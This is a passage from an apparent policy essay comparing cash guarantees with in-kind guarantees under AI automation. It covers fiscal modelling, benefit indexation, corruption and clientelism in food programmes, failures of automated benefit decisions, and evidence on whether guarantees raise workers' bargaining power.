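The Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued in 1998 that coverage determines how much support a welfare programme gets. If only the poor receive a benefit, middle-class voters keep it small because they pay for it without receiving it. If they receive it too, they will accept a much larger budget. For example, a hypothetical scheme that costs 1% of national income and gives 80% of its budget to the poorest third provides them with 0.8% of national income, while one that costs 4% and divides its budget equally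 among everyone provides them with 1.3%.

Korpi and Palme found that, among 11 rich countries in the 1980s, those that aimed more of their benefits at the poor reduced inequality less. They called this the paradox of redistribution.

Later tests weakened the claim. In 2011, Lane Kenworthy found that the link between targeting and weak redistribution had largely disappeared by the 2000s. In 2013, Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist studied more countries and also found no clear link. Some countries now combine large budgets with fairly strong targeting. Denmark, for example, helps almost everyone but gives more to people with less.

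Even if Korpi and Palme's original result holds, it doesn't clearly support UBI. The systems that did best in their data paid higher benefits to people who had earned more, which kept the middle class from relying on private insurance. Korpi and Palme expected equal payments to everyone to do less well. Earnings-related benefits, like unemployment insurance, would miss people who had never been hired.

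The programmes described above offer a rough test of whether coverage matters more than form.

| Programme | Form | Coverage | Rises automatically with prices | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security | Cash | Nearly all older people | Yes | Kept its value |
| Iran's payments | Cash | Nearly everyone at first | No | Lost half their value in three years |
| Alaska's dividend | Cash | Nearly everyone | No | Cut, but still paid |
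| US cash welfare | Cash | Poor families | No | Eroded, then mostly withdrawn |
| SNAP | Voucher | Poor households | Yes | Kept its value for those who still qualified, but fewer will |
| Sri Lanka's food stamps | Voucher | Poorer half | No | Lost 60% of their value in seven years |

In this small group, automatic increases are a better predictor of whether a benefit keeps its value than its coverage or whether it comes as cash or goods. Broad coverage seems to help a programme survive, but it did not keep payments large in Alaska or Iran, or stop British governments from selling council homes under the Right to Buy. Narrow coverage seems to make outright cuts easier.

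Sri Lanka fits the Korpi and Palme argument quite well, because the government removed the richer half of the population from the scheme less than two years before it froze benefits for everyone else. But both steps were part of one programme of market reforms, so the government might have frozen the stamps anyway. Six cases from countries with very different economies cannot settle the question.

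### What automation does to the budget

AI could make a guarantee harder to pay for even while it makes the country richer. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) model this for the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. Governments there tax wages at about 37% and income from capital at about 20%. When machines take over tasks, income shifts from wages to capital, so tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy.

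Public services may not get cheaper in the meantime. Schools and hospitals depend on people more than factories do, so they save less when machines improve, and they have to match any wage increases in the rest of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

The two effects together change the government's deficit, before interest payments and as a share of the economy, by

$$\Delta\,\text{deficit} = (1+\tau_c)\,\Delta s_E - (\tau_L - \tau_K)\,\Delta s_L$$

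- $s_E$ is spending on public services as a share of the economy.
- $s_L$ is labour's share of income.
- $\tau_L$, $\tau_K$ and $\tau_c$ are the tax rates on labour, capital and private consumption.

In the main scenario, machines take over another 5% of all tasks in the private sector and another 2.5% in public services. Output grows by about 12%, but wages rise by 2.8% while capital income rises by 23%, so labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points. Because the tax rate on labour is 17.4 points higher than the rate on capital, this shift reduces government revenue by 0.79% of the economy. The rising relative cost of services adds another 0.09% to the deficit, which grows by about 0.9%, almost entirely because of lost tax revenue.

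This assumes that public services grow by about 11% in this scenario, as people get richer and want more of them. If the government provided no more schooling or healthcare than before, the deficit would shrink by 1.5% of the economy instead. The deficit would stay the same if services grew by 7.3%, so they could improve a good deal without new taxes, but not as fast as people would want.

In the model, automating public services faster does not solve the problem. It makes each hospital visit cheaper, but the extra output goes to the owners of capital, and people then want more services. If public services automate as fast as the private sector, the deficit worsens slightly more than if they don't automate at all.

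Bastani and colleagues present these scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts, and assume that everyone who wants a job has one. Unemployment would reduce tax revenue further and add to benefit spending. The public services in the scenarios are mainly health, education, social care, public administration and defence, so the results are of little use for estimating the cost of free food or electricity, which AI might make much cheaper to supply.

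### How cash falls behind

Cash benefits look much more affordable in the same model, because under most indexation rules they grow more slowly than the economy. In 2023 EU governments spent 17.6% of GDP on cash benefits, including pensions. The table shows how a pension of €1,000 a month would change in the main scenario under different indexation rules.

| The pension rises with | New pension, at constant prices | Cash benefits as a share of the economy |
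|---|---|---|
| Prices | €1,000 | 15.6% |
| Wages | €1,028 | 16.1% |
| National income | €1,126 | 17.6% |

Price indexation saves the government about 2% of the economy, more than twice what it needs to cover the worsening deficit. The budget could look healthy while pensioners received none of the gains from automation. They would be no poorer than before, but everyone whose income grew could outbid them for scarce things such as homes in good locations.

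In 1980 the British government stopped linking increases in the basic state pension to earnings and linked them to prices alone. Over the next three decades the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth, even though almost every older person received it. Since 2011 governments have raised it by the highest of price inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%.

Price indexation can even leave poor households worse off than before if AI makes most goods cheaper while rents rise. Suppose rents go up by 30% and everything else gets 20% cheaper. For a household that spends 40% of its budget on rent, the two changes cancel out. If the official index is based on that household's spending, benefits don't rise. But a poorer household that spends 60% on rent would need 10% more money to buy what it bought before. A separate index for poor households would fix this, and a guaranteed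 home at a fixed rent would avoid the problem for whoever had one.

Wage indexation is riskier still when the guarantee is meant to protect people from falling wages. Bastani and colleagues also model a case where the supply of capital can't grow. Wages then fall by 9 to 10%, and a benefit linked to wages would fall with them.

Linking benefits to national income would give recipients a constant share of a growing economy, but it would also remove the saving that makes cash look cheap. A government that did this and let services grow with demand would see its budget worsen by the full amount, nearly 1% of the economy. Capital income would by then make up a little over half of the EU economy, so raising the tax on it from about 20% to a little over 21% would cover the gap, if owners did not move their money or invest less. Writing the link into permanent law would protect it from yearly budget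 fights, though not from a later government that no longer needed its citizens.

The deficit grows more if foreigners own the new capital. If foreign investors finance all of it and pay tax only in their own countries, the deficit grows by 2.9% of the economy, whether or not services expand. If governments instead tax capital where companies use it, the deficit grows by only 0.8% when services expand. For a European country that imports most of its AI, the survival of a guarantee may therefore depend more on the power to tax foreign owners than on whether the guarantee provides cash or services.

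## Corruption, political control and dependence on suppliers

Everyone who helps deliver guaranteed goods or income has a chance to take a share or attach a condition. The people involved differ because grain needs warehouses, lorries and shops, while cash needs a register of recipients, a payment system and somewhere to spend it.

### Officials and the missing rice

After Indonesia's economy collapsed in 1997–98, the government let poor households buy 20 kg of rice a month at about 60% below the market price. Village heads usually collected the rice, chose who could buy it and sent the payments back. Most villagers had to rely on them to find out how much rice their village was due. In one village, residents said that deliveries had stopped by early 2001, but the warehouse recorded 1.6 tonnes going there every month.

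In *Corruption and the Costs of Redistribution*, Olken (2005) measured the theft by comparing warehouse records for 100 villages with a survey that asked households whether they had received rice. The survey didn't ask how much, so he assumed that every recipient got the full 20 kg. If a warehouse sent 1,000 kg to a village where 40 households reported receiving rice, those households would account for at most 800 kg, so at least 200 kg would be missing.

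On this generous assumption, 17.8% of the rice disappeared. If recipients got 15 kg each, the figure rises to 28%. Even that may be too low, because in a separate 1999 survey 68% of recipients said they got less than 10 kg.

The worst tenth of the village records accounted for 61% of the missing rice, and two-thirds of the records showed no loss. If the rice had only seemed to be missing because villagers forgot or hid what they had received, most villages would have shown a loss. Olken calculated that the theft may have been large enough to cancel the programme's whole benefit to society.

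In India, Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera compared the subsidised grain the government released with what households told national surveys they had bought.

| Share of grain missing | 2004–05 | 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 54% | 42% |
| Bihar | 91% | 24% |
| Chhattisgarh | 52% | 9% |

Researchers at ICRIER, an Indian think tank, used a slightly different method and estimated the national loss at 28% in 2022–23, down from 46% in 2011–12. Chhattisgarh improved without switching to cash. It transferred ration shops from private dealers to co-operatives, village councils and women's groups, and had state lorries deliver the grain to the shops.

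Subsidised grain is tempting to steal because it can be resold at the higher market price. If a ration shop must sell rice at 2 rupees a kilogram and the market pays 25, the shopkeeper gains 23 rupees on every kilogram he sells there instead. Cash removes this incentive, though officials can still steal it or claim payments for people who don't exist.

### Replacing grain with bank transfers

In 2015, India's government began testing cash in place of subsidised grain in three union territories, small areas under national control. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar surveyed recipients repeatedly. Official records showed that almost every transfer succeeded, but after about a year roughly a fifth of recipients still said they weren't getting their money.

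Some of the "missing" payments were probably sitting in accounts that people had not checked, or had forgotten they had, rather than stolen. In a later assessment of two of the territories, MicroSave (2018) found that recipients got no text message when the money arrived, so they had to keep visiting a bank or cash machine to find out. MicroSave also reported that people who couldn't predict their payments spent them on grain and had less left for lentils and other protein.

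Despite these problems, about two-thirds of recipients in the economists' last survey preferred cash to the ration shop. The territories were a favourable place to try cash transfers because they had enough bank branches and cash machines. A transfer bypasses a dishonest shopkeeper, but a family whose transfer fails has no grain to fall back on.

### Fingerprints at the counter

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar also ran two large experiments on biometric checks, with very different results. The one in Andhra Pradesh covered cash pensions and public works wages in an area with about 19 million people. Paying through biometric smartcards reduced theft from the works programme by 41%, and people did not lose access. The government kept paying people without a card, and after two years only about half of payments used the new system.

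The state of Jharkhand was stricter, requiring people to prove their identity, normally with a fingerprint, before they could buy subsidised grain. The experiment covered an area with 15 million beneficiaries. At first the checks did not reduce theft, because a fingerprint proves that a customer came to the shop but not how much grain she took home. People who had not linked an identity number to their ration card, nearly a quarter of the total, received 10% less than before.

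Jharkhand then used the fingerprint records to work out how much grain each shop should still have in stock, and cut deliveries accordingly. Theft fell sharply. But between a fifth and a third of the saving came from households receiving less grain, because shopkeepers who no longer had that stock passed the shortage on to their customers.

Stricter checks would carry the same risk in a cash programme. Andhra Pradesh avoided it by allowing another way to get paid, which also left some room for fraud.

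### Venezuela's food boxes

Politicians gain more from a benefit they can withhold than from one people receive automatically. Venezuela's government began selling boxes of subsidised food in 2016, when falling oil revenue made its price subsidies unaffordable, and the boxes eventually reached around 90% of households.

*How Clientelism Works* (Rodríguez, 2024) describes how local committees ran the scheme. Pro-government organisations appointed most of each committee's nine members. A neighbour typically handed out the boxes to no more than 15 families, and would know which rallies they had attended, but not how they had voted. One committee member told a Venezuelan charity that people who opposed the government shouldn't ask for food.

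The electronic Fatherland Card tied this system to elections. During the 2017 regional elections, people had to renew their cards at booths beside the polling stations, according to the Wilson Center's *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections*. In 2018 Nicolás Maduro, then president, told a campaign rally that he was thinking of a prize for those who voted with the card, and said, "You give, I give." The government also used the card to pay cash bonuses, so replacing the boxes with money would not have ended this kind of control.

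CSIS's *The Maduro Diet* reports that 83% of pro-Maduro voters called the boxes their main source of food, compared with 14% of independents. Favouritism could explain the gap, but Rodríguez points out that a party's supporters are also more willing to sign up for a scheme their party runs.

Rodríguez avoids this problem by studying an election that almost nobody expected. In November 2021 the opposition won the governorship of Barinas, the home state of Maduro's predecessor Hugo Chávez. The Supreme Court annulled the result and ordered a new election for January. Rodríguez used a survey of 2,500 household heads in Barinas and neighbouring Apure, which had no new election. He estimates that the new election multiplied the odds of receiving a box in Barinas by 3.9.

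The extra boxes went disproportionately to people who might change sides. The election increased the number of boxes received by minor-party voters by about 26% more than the number received by government voters. But the overall result depends on the method. The share of all households receiving a box rose less in Barinas than in Apure between the two elections, and the estimated increase in the number of boxes is only borderline significant.

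The opposition won again, by 14 points. People who got more food boxes were somewhat more likely to switch to the government, but once Rodríguez allows for differences between municipalities, this link could be due to chance. There is good evidence that Venezuela's government used food to seek votes, but much less evidence that the food won it many votes.

### Water tanks and cash grants

Two experiments tested the reverse, whether people who are more secure depend less on politicians. In Brazil's dry north-east, many poor people ask local politicians for water, medicine or medical treatment, and may vote for them in return. For *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022), Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues worked with a charity that builds household cisterns, which store up to 16,000 litres of rainwater from the roof and cost about $1,000 each. They studied 1,308 households in 425 neighbourhoods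 and randomly chose 189 of the neighbourhoods to receive cisterns. Local politicians had no say in who got one.

The cisterns reduced the share of people asking politicians for private favours by 3.0 percentage points, or 17%. Among people who were probably already trading votes for favours, the share fell by 10.9 points, or 38%. The overall result holds when Bobonis and colleagues leave out requests for water, so fewer people asked for other favours too.

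Bobonis and colleagues also measured the effect on votes, using totals from individual voting machines so that ballots stayed secret. Brazil assigns every voter to a machine, and the number of people assigned a cistern varied at random between machines in the same polling place. They estimate that being assigned a cistern made a person 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. The effect of actually having a cistern may be larger, because some people assigned one had not yet received it and a fifth of the comparison group had got one elsewhere.

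Other researchers reproduced these results but questioned how the study identified people who trade votes for favours. In *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"*, Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues reply that the effect is still larger for this group when it is defined more strictly.

Cash seems to have had a similar effect in Uganda, though the evidence is weaker. *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2017) studied a government programme that paid groups of young people to train and start trades such as carpentry. The programme chose 265 of 535 eligible groups at random and gave them about $382 per member, roughly a year's income. Only eight of the chosen groups said they had lost the whole grant to theft or diversion. Four years later, recipients earned 38% more than the comparison group.

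Recipients did not reward the ruling party with more support. In the comparison group, 88% said they had backed the president in the 2011 election, and recipients were 4 percentage points less likely to say so. About 7% of recipients had worked to get the opposition elected, compared with 4% of the comparison group. In district council races where a ruling-party councillor was standing again, recipients were 12.5 points less likely to support that councillor.

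These results are self-reported, and politics was not the experiment's main subject. The fall in the president's vote is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. The published version, *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?* (Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala, 2018), calls the shift towards the opposition slight.

Cash can also win votes. Blattman and colleagues cite a study of a cash programme in Uruguay that found recipient households were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. Uruguay selected recipients largely by a poverty score, so the result doesn't show that anyone had to trade a vote for the money. People may simply have rewarded a government that helped them, as voters in a democracy are entitled to do.

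Neither the Brazilian charity nor the Ugandan government could easily take back what it had given. A monthly basic income is different, because the government can stop the next payment, as Venezuela's could withhold the next box. Goods delivered by neighbours give politicians more chances to single out opponents than an automatic bank transfer does. But a cash payment that somebody can switch off for one person is no safer than a food box, and a cistern or a lump sum is safer than either. (Even a cistern doesn't bring complete independence. In drought its owner may need deliveries of water by lorry.)

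### Suppliers who profit from the programme

Companies that supply goods for a guarantee programme have a reason to keep it in the form that pays them best. American law requires at least half of the food aid the government ships abroad to travel on American-flagged vessels. In 2013 the Obama administration proposed letting up to 45% of the main food aid programme's budget be spent on cash, vouchers or food bought closer to the people who needed it. Shipping companies, farm groups and some charities opposed the plan, and Congress accepted only a small part of it.

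Such lobbying raises costs, but it can also protect recipients, as it did when farming interests defended American food stamps.

In Venezuela, suppliers' profits and political control were hard to separate. Kharon's *Venezuela's Corrupt State-Run Food Program* (2018) reports that the United States, Colombia, Mexico and Panama jointly condemned the "large-scale theft of funds" from the food box programme. Their statement alone proves little, because all four had poor relations with Maduro or reason to distance themselves from the contracts. But Aponte Blank (2020), in *El CLAP y la Gran Corrupción del siglo XXI en Venezuela*, also concludes that the scheme's survival is difficult to separate from the interests that profited from corruption.

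Cash programmes can also be exploited, both by landlords and shopkeepers who raise their prices and by the company that makes the payments. In 2012 a private contractor, Cash Paymaster Services, began paying South Africa's social grants nationwide. The Constitutional Court ruled its contract invalid in 2013, but the government failed to arrange a replacement. In 2017 the court had to let the company continue for another year because millions of people would otherwise have gone unpaid. Meanwhile, its sister companies had been selling recipients loans and prepaid airtime and deducting the cost from their grants.

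A monopoly supplier of goods can have even more power, as workers found when employers paid them in goods from a company shop. A grant recipient can at least choose where to spend the money.

### When software decides who qualifies

Governments have already let software make decisions about benefits, with some disastrous results. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, took people's yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six. The system would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work, and the government would ask her to repay benefits she had been entitled to. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

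Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud through a computer system built by private contractors. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong.

Neither system needed advanced AI, and both handled cash. More capable AI might make fewer mistakes and could help people complete forms or find benefits they are missing. It could also repeat an error across a country before anybody noticed, or produce explanations that sound convincing but have little to do with how it reached its decision.

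An AI company could end up checking who qualifies, making the payments and supplying services such as tutoring or medical advice. The danger of wrongful refusals is well documented, and a government can become unable to replace a contractor, as happened in South Africa. Whether an AI company would use such a position to resist taxes or regulation is still conjecture. A minister who needs a year to find another supplier has an obvious reason to avoid a dispute, even if the company makes no explicit threat.

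In-kind guarantees would probably make governments more dependent on their suppliers than cash would. To replace a payments company, a government has to move accounts and records. Replacing the company behind an AI medical service may also involve moving patients' histories, retraining staff and testing whether the new system is safe. Cash would let people choose between AI services, but this helps little if one company supplies them all.

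### Which safeguards work

Telling people exactly what they are owed is cheap and has the strongest experimental support. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018) tested this in more than 550 Indonesian villages. In some of the villages, the government mailed eligible households cards with information about the subsidised rice programme. Eligible households received 26% more subsidy in the villages with cards, and ineligible households received no less, so the gain came from reduced leakage. Olken, who worked on the experiment, told Wyoming Public Media that the card "changes your bargaining power", because village leaders no longer had a monopoly on information.

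Eligible households had been receiving only about a third of the intended subsidy, so an increase of 26% would bring them to roughly 42% of it. Knowing the rules also does little to help someone whose local official openly favours his own party's supporters.

Letting people choose their provider helps when one shop cheats and another is within reach, but it requires a shared record so that nobody can claim twice. India now lets families collect their grain from any ration shop in the country, and the shops normally use biometric checks to track claims. This lets a family leave a dishonest shopkeeper but makes it rely more on fingerprint readers.

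Offline access protects people when that reader, or the network behind it, fails. The Andhra Pradesh experiment suggests that a government can keep an alternative available and still cut theft substantially. A shopkeeper could abuse the alternative by pretending that the machine is broken, so inspectors should look first at shops that report unusually many failures. These inspections would be much better targeted than turning away every customer whose fingerprint doesn't scan.

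The right to appeal to a human matters most when software makes the decision. Such appeals have less experimental evidence behind them, but Robodebt and the Michigan system both show what can happen without a proper check. The person hearing the appeal needs access to the records and the authority to overrule the software. Payments should continue during the appeal, because otherwise a family that wins after three months will have gone without the money for that time.

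Delivering benefits through two separate channels helps protect people against system failures and hostile officials. A household that receives some cash through a bank and some free electricity through its meter still has one if the other stops. If two benefits depend on the same card or database, one official or one software error can cut off both. Venezuela's government, for example, used one card for both food and cash bonuses.

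## Whether a guarantee lets people refuse bad work

Many supporters of guarantees want them to prevent poverty and also to let people refuse dangerous, humiliating or badly paid jobs and get better terms in the jobs they take. Getting better terms is harder than refusing a job, because the employer has to need the worker.

### The power to say no

Widerquist (2013), in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*, separates two meanings of freedom. In the first, people are more or less free depending on how many things others stop them from doing. The second is the freedom a slave lacks, which Widerquist thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to. He defines it as the power to work with willing people or refuse to, which he shortens to "the power to say no".

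Widerquist illustrates the point with a story about a student who drives home past a small casino in the Nevada desert. The games are unfair, but nobody has to play. Twenty years later, casinos own all the land in the state, and the only legal way to get food or a bed is to work for one of them. Each owner can tell her that she is free to leave, but she can only go to another casino. He concludes that a choice of employers does not make people free if they must serve one of them to survive. A basic income would let them live without any employer's permission.

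Free goods could also let people refuse bad work, though they would need some cash for whatever wasn't provided. Either form of guarantee has to be enough to live on.

Birnbaum and De Wispelaere (2020), in *Exit strategy or exit trap?*, doubt that a basic income of a politically realistic size would do much for people in insecure jobs. An employer improves his offer only if he believes the worker will otherwise leave, and she may have good reasons to stay:

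- Her job may give her a pension, sickness pay or health insurance that a basic income would not replace.
- A spell out of work, or a bad reference, can harm her chances of getting the next job.
- Her mother may look after the children for free, which ties her to jobs nearby.
- She may value her colleagues, or feel ashamed to be unemployed.

Employers know all this, so they can ignore the threat. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere add that a basic income could leave workers worse off. The government might pay for it by cutting other support. Employers might offer more part-time and low-paid jobs, because workers with a basic income can afford to take them. When jobs are scarce, employers can easily replace anyone who quits. Those who want to automate may also find it more socially acceptable to dismiss people who have something to live on. Liu's *Beyond Redistribution* makes a similar point about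 automation and argues that workers need unions and a say in how companies use technology.

These objections are strongest against a small basic income meant to help workers win better terms. They are weaker against Widerquist's argument, because a person with enough to live on can leave a bad job without a better one to go to. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere accept that a generous payment, combined with other support, could make leaving work a realistic choice.

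### How a worker and an employer split the gains

A simple model shows how much a guarantee might change wages. Suppose a worker produces goods worth 20 and, without the job, could get 4 from odd jobs and help from relatives. Any wage between 4 and 20 leaves both her and the employer better off than no deal, so they bargain over a surplus of 16.

A standard prediction, named after the mathematician John Nash, is that two equally strong bargainers settle on the wage that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. An extra dollar usually matters less to people who already have more, and a logarithm is a common way to represent this. If the worker produces $y$ and gets a grant $g$ whether or not she works, the wage $w$ is the one that maximises

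$$\left[\ln(w+g)-\ln(4+g)\right]\times(y-w)$$

The bracket is the worker's gain from taking the job, and $y-w$ is the employer's profit.

| Guarantee | Wage if she produces 20 | Wage if she produces 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 4.95 |
| 10, in work or out | 11.2 | 4.98 |
| 1, only when out of work | 11.1 | 5.49 |
| 10, only when out of work | 16.9 | No deal |

With no grant, the worker gets less than half of the surplus, because living on 4 would hurt her more than losing a profit of 10 would hurt the employer. A grant of 10 makes her less desperate, so she holds out for more. But she keeps the grant if she takes the job, so the grant doesn't change how much money she gains by working. No grant, however large, can raise her wage above 12, which would split the surplus evenly.

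A benefit that stops when she starts work raises her wage far more than an unconditional benefit of the same size, because it directly raises what she gets if she refuses the job. A benefit of 1 paid only to people out of work raises her wage almost as much as an unconditional 10. The conditional benefit also gives her a reason not to work. If she produces only 6 and can get 14 by staying at home, no wage is acceptable to both her and the employer.

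Now suppose AI can do most of her job, so that hiring her adds only 6. The surplus falls to 2, and the unconditional grant raises her wage by only 0.03. If AI reduced what she adds to below 4, no wage would be acceptable to both sides. Free food and housing that she values at 10 and keeps while employed would have the same effect as the grant. Either way, her leverage over employers shrinks as her labour loses value.

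The fall is less extreme if AI also reduces what she can get without the employer. If odd jobs now bring in only 1 instead of 4, the grant raises her wage from 2.9 to 3.4. Most of her income would still come from the grant.

The grant does make it easier for her to leave a cruel manager, even though she has almost no chance of getting a raise out of him. When she produces 6, quitting costs her 19% of her income without a grant but only 7% with one.

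### Do better benefits raise wages?

Actual wages seem to respond even less than the model predicts. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues studied four Austrian reforms between 1976 and 2001 that raised unemployment benefits for some workers but not others, depending on their past pay. Austria is a good place to test the theory because people who quit can also claim benefits after waiting 28 days.

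Their version of the model predicts how much the wage rises for each extra dollar of benefit:

$$\frac{dw}{db}=\frac{(1-\phi)\,\tau}{1-(1-\phi)(1-\tau)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the surplus that the worker gets, and $\tau$ is the share of the time after leaving a job that she expects to spend out of work. Jäger and colleagues set both at about 0.1, which gives a rise of about 48 cents. Allowing for people who do not claim, or whose benefits run out, reduces it to 24 cents. (The prediction is this high because a worker with little bargaining power is paid little more than her outside option, so her wage follows it closely. With an equal split, the formula gives about 9 cents.)

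The measured rise was less than 1 cent, and Jäger and colleagues can rule out anything above 3 cents in their preferred estimate. Wages responded just as little among low-paid workers, people likely to face long unemployment, and people hired straight from unemployment.

This supports the view that threatening to quit and live on benefits has little effect on employers. One explanation is that workers bargain with offers from rival employers instead. If so, a guarantee would not replace the bargaining power people lose when AI leaves fewer employers competing for them. The Austrian reforms are weaker evidence about a permanent income that is enough to live on, because people on unemployment benefit normally have to look for work.

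In the 1970s, an experiment called Mincome offered all poor households in Dauphin, a small Canadian town, a guaranteed income large enough to meet their basic needs. The sociologist David Calnitsky found that firms there received fewer applications, raised the wages they advertised and paid new staff more. Advertised wages at comparison firms elsewhere did not grow.

Birnbaum and De Wispelaere reply that employers paid more because they were short of staff, not because workers threatened to leave. Some people, mainly young parents and teenagers finishing school, had worked less. Higher pay would still benefit the people who kept working. But employers would raise pay only if they had no cheaper way to fill the gap, and today they might automate the job.

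### What people did with the money

A trial by OpenResearch gives the most detailed recent evidence on how individuals use a guarantee. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compares 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month with 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

| Outcome | Effect of the larger payment |
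|---|---|
| Share in the labour market | 3.9 percentage points lower |
| Hours worked | 1 to 2 a week fewer |
| Yearly income, leaving out the payments | About $1,800 lower |
| Average spell without a job | 0.8 months longer, against 7.8 months in the comparison group |
| Quality of jobs | No improvement |

Recipients did not end up in better work. They were more likely to have applied for a job recently but applied for fewer jobs on average, which might suggest that they were choosier. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and can rule out even small improvements, including a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour. Recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure.

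On Widerquist's view, the power to say no exists partly so that people can work an hour less when they would rather not work it, though a critic could call this a disappointing use of public money. The trial offers some evidence that cash gives people this power, but none that it leads them to better jobs. It could not test for the effect seen in Dauphin, because too few people in any one place received the money to leave employers short of staff.

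In some other American trials, people did not work less. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, reports that payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised trials. All but four of the trials paid fewer than 500 people, so many of the individual results are imprecise.

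In Hyderabad, India, people used cash to work less at the same jobs. Howard and Mathur (2025), in *Basic Income, Labour Power, and the Exit Option*, describe a project that paid about 350 households for 18 months in settlements where many people collect rubbish for a living. The money came to about a quarter of household income, and 95% of participants stayed in the same employment. But the share of households working seven days a week fell from 55% to 39% by the halfway point. It rose to 46% by the end, perhaps because people knew the payments were about to stop. The project had no comparison group, so other changes in the city may explain part of this.

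Participants gave several reasons for staying in their jobs. Caste limited which other work they could get, and some rubbish collectors preferred having no boss. But young men who worked at function halls said they felt able to refuse late shifts, and hundreds of rubbish collectors formed a group to demand insurance and identity cards. Howard and Mathur think the group would not have formed without the community organisers the project had also paid for.

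### Would people give up work altogether?

Most workers say they would quit their jobs if they were guaranteed a large enough income. For *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a polling company surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. It asked the 7,106 who had jobs what share of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income to quit. The offers started at 60% and rose in steps of 10 percentage points, and people would keep benefits such as health insurance and pensions.

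Just over half would quit for 80% of their pay or less, and about three-quarters would quit for full pay. But 20% would refuse even 120% of their pay, and this share differed little between rich and poor workers. It was highest in the Indian sample, at 29%, though that sample was mostly urban graduates.

Jacobs reasons that the payment has to cover the lost wage plus whatever else the job provides, such as purpose, companionship or status, minus what people would get from life outside it. By that reasoning, the many people who would accept less than their full salary expect to be happier without the job. AI could take the work of people who refused 120% without their consent, and they would then lose something that money may not replace.

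The survey question described a much more generous guarantee than most proposals do. A UBI of $12,000 a year equals the survey's lowest offer only for someone who earns $20,000. Unlike a UBI, the imagined payment would also go only to people who quit, like the out-of-work benefit in the model. People in the American trial could keep both the money and their jobs, and their actual behaviour changed far less.

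### What services do to bargaining power

Health insurance is the service most closely tied to jobs in the United States, so changes in public insurance show whether providing a service publicly can make people less dependent on a job. In 2005 Tennessee removed about 170,000 adults from its public programme. The economists Craig Garthwaite, Tal Gross and Matthew Notowidigdo found that employment then rose, mainly in jobs of at least 20 hours a week that came with private insurance. This suggests that public insurance had let some people stay out of work, and that they took jobs largely to get covered again.

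Later research casts doubt on how large the effect was. Thomas DeLeire used a survey that followed the same people over time and found no rise in employment. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply for its public insurance, and researchers found no significant effect on employment there either. Someone who is ill still loses less by quitting if they have public insurance, but it may not change what most people do. None of these studies shows that public insurance raises wages.

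In the University College London plan for free services, Portes and colleagues say that the services would increase workers' bargaining power. They also say that pay could fall by up to 30% and still leave people with more money after living costs. Their report lists the effects on the labour market as a question for further research, so neither claim rests on a wage forecast.

The 30% figure seems to come from the combined value of all the services, £126 a week, which is 30% of take-home pay of about £420. Most workers would gain much less than £126. For someone on the same pay who gained only free phone and internet, a pay cut of just over 1% would cancel the benefit, and a 30% cut would leave them much poorer.

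Both claims can be true, but of different services. A free home that a worker keeps whether or not she has a job makes her less desperate, which raises her wage slightly in the model. A free bus that she needs only to get to work lowers her wage. Suppose the worker who produces 20 has to spend 2 on fares. She and the employer agree on a wage of 11.6, which leaves her with 9.6. If the government makes the bus free, the wage falls to 10.3. Of the 2 she saves on fares, she keeps 0.7 and the employer gets 1.3.

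But the bus may also let her reach more employers, whose competition would push her wage back up. A minimum wage would limit how far it could fall. Portes and colleagues are wary of minimum wages, which they think rule out small jobs that people might otherwise find worthwhile. Birnbaum and De Wispelaere quote a similar argument from Van Parijs in 1992, that a basic income would weaken the case for minimum wage laws. A government that removed the minimum wage when it introduced either guarantee would be relying on workers' bargaining power, which the Austrian and American evidence suggests many would lack.

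### When the employer supplies the goods

Free goods can also tie people to a job if the employer provides them. Under what the British called the truck system, employers paid workers partly in goods, or in tokens that only the company's own shop accepted. The shop could charge high prices, which in effect cut workers' pay. Workers who bought on credit could fall into debt to their employer, and those paid in tokens found it hard to save cash to move. Britain's Truck Act of 1831 required employers in many trades to pay wages in coin.

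American coal companies ran similar stores into the twentieth century, and songs and union speeches described miners as trapped in permanent debt to them. The economic historian Price Fishback found that this was exaggerated. Store prices were often close to those of independent shops nearby, many miners received a good part of their pay in cash, and most were not permanently in debt. Mines competed for workers, so a company whose store overcharged had to offer higher wages. That protection depends on employers needing workers, so it would weaken if machines could do the mining.

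Company housing gave employers a more direct kind of power. A miner who lost his job could also lose his home, and companies used this against strikers. In Matewan, West Virginia, in 1920, detectives working for a coal company evicted the families of miners who had joined a union.

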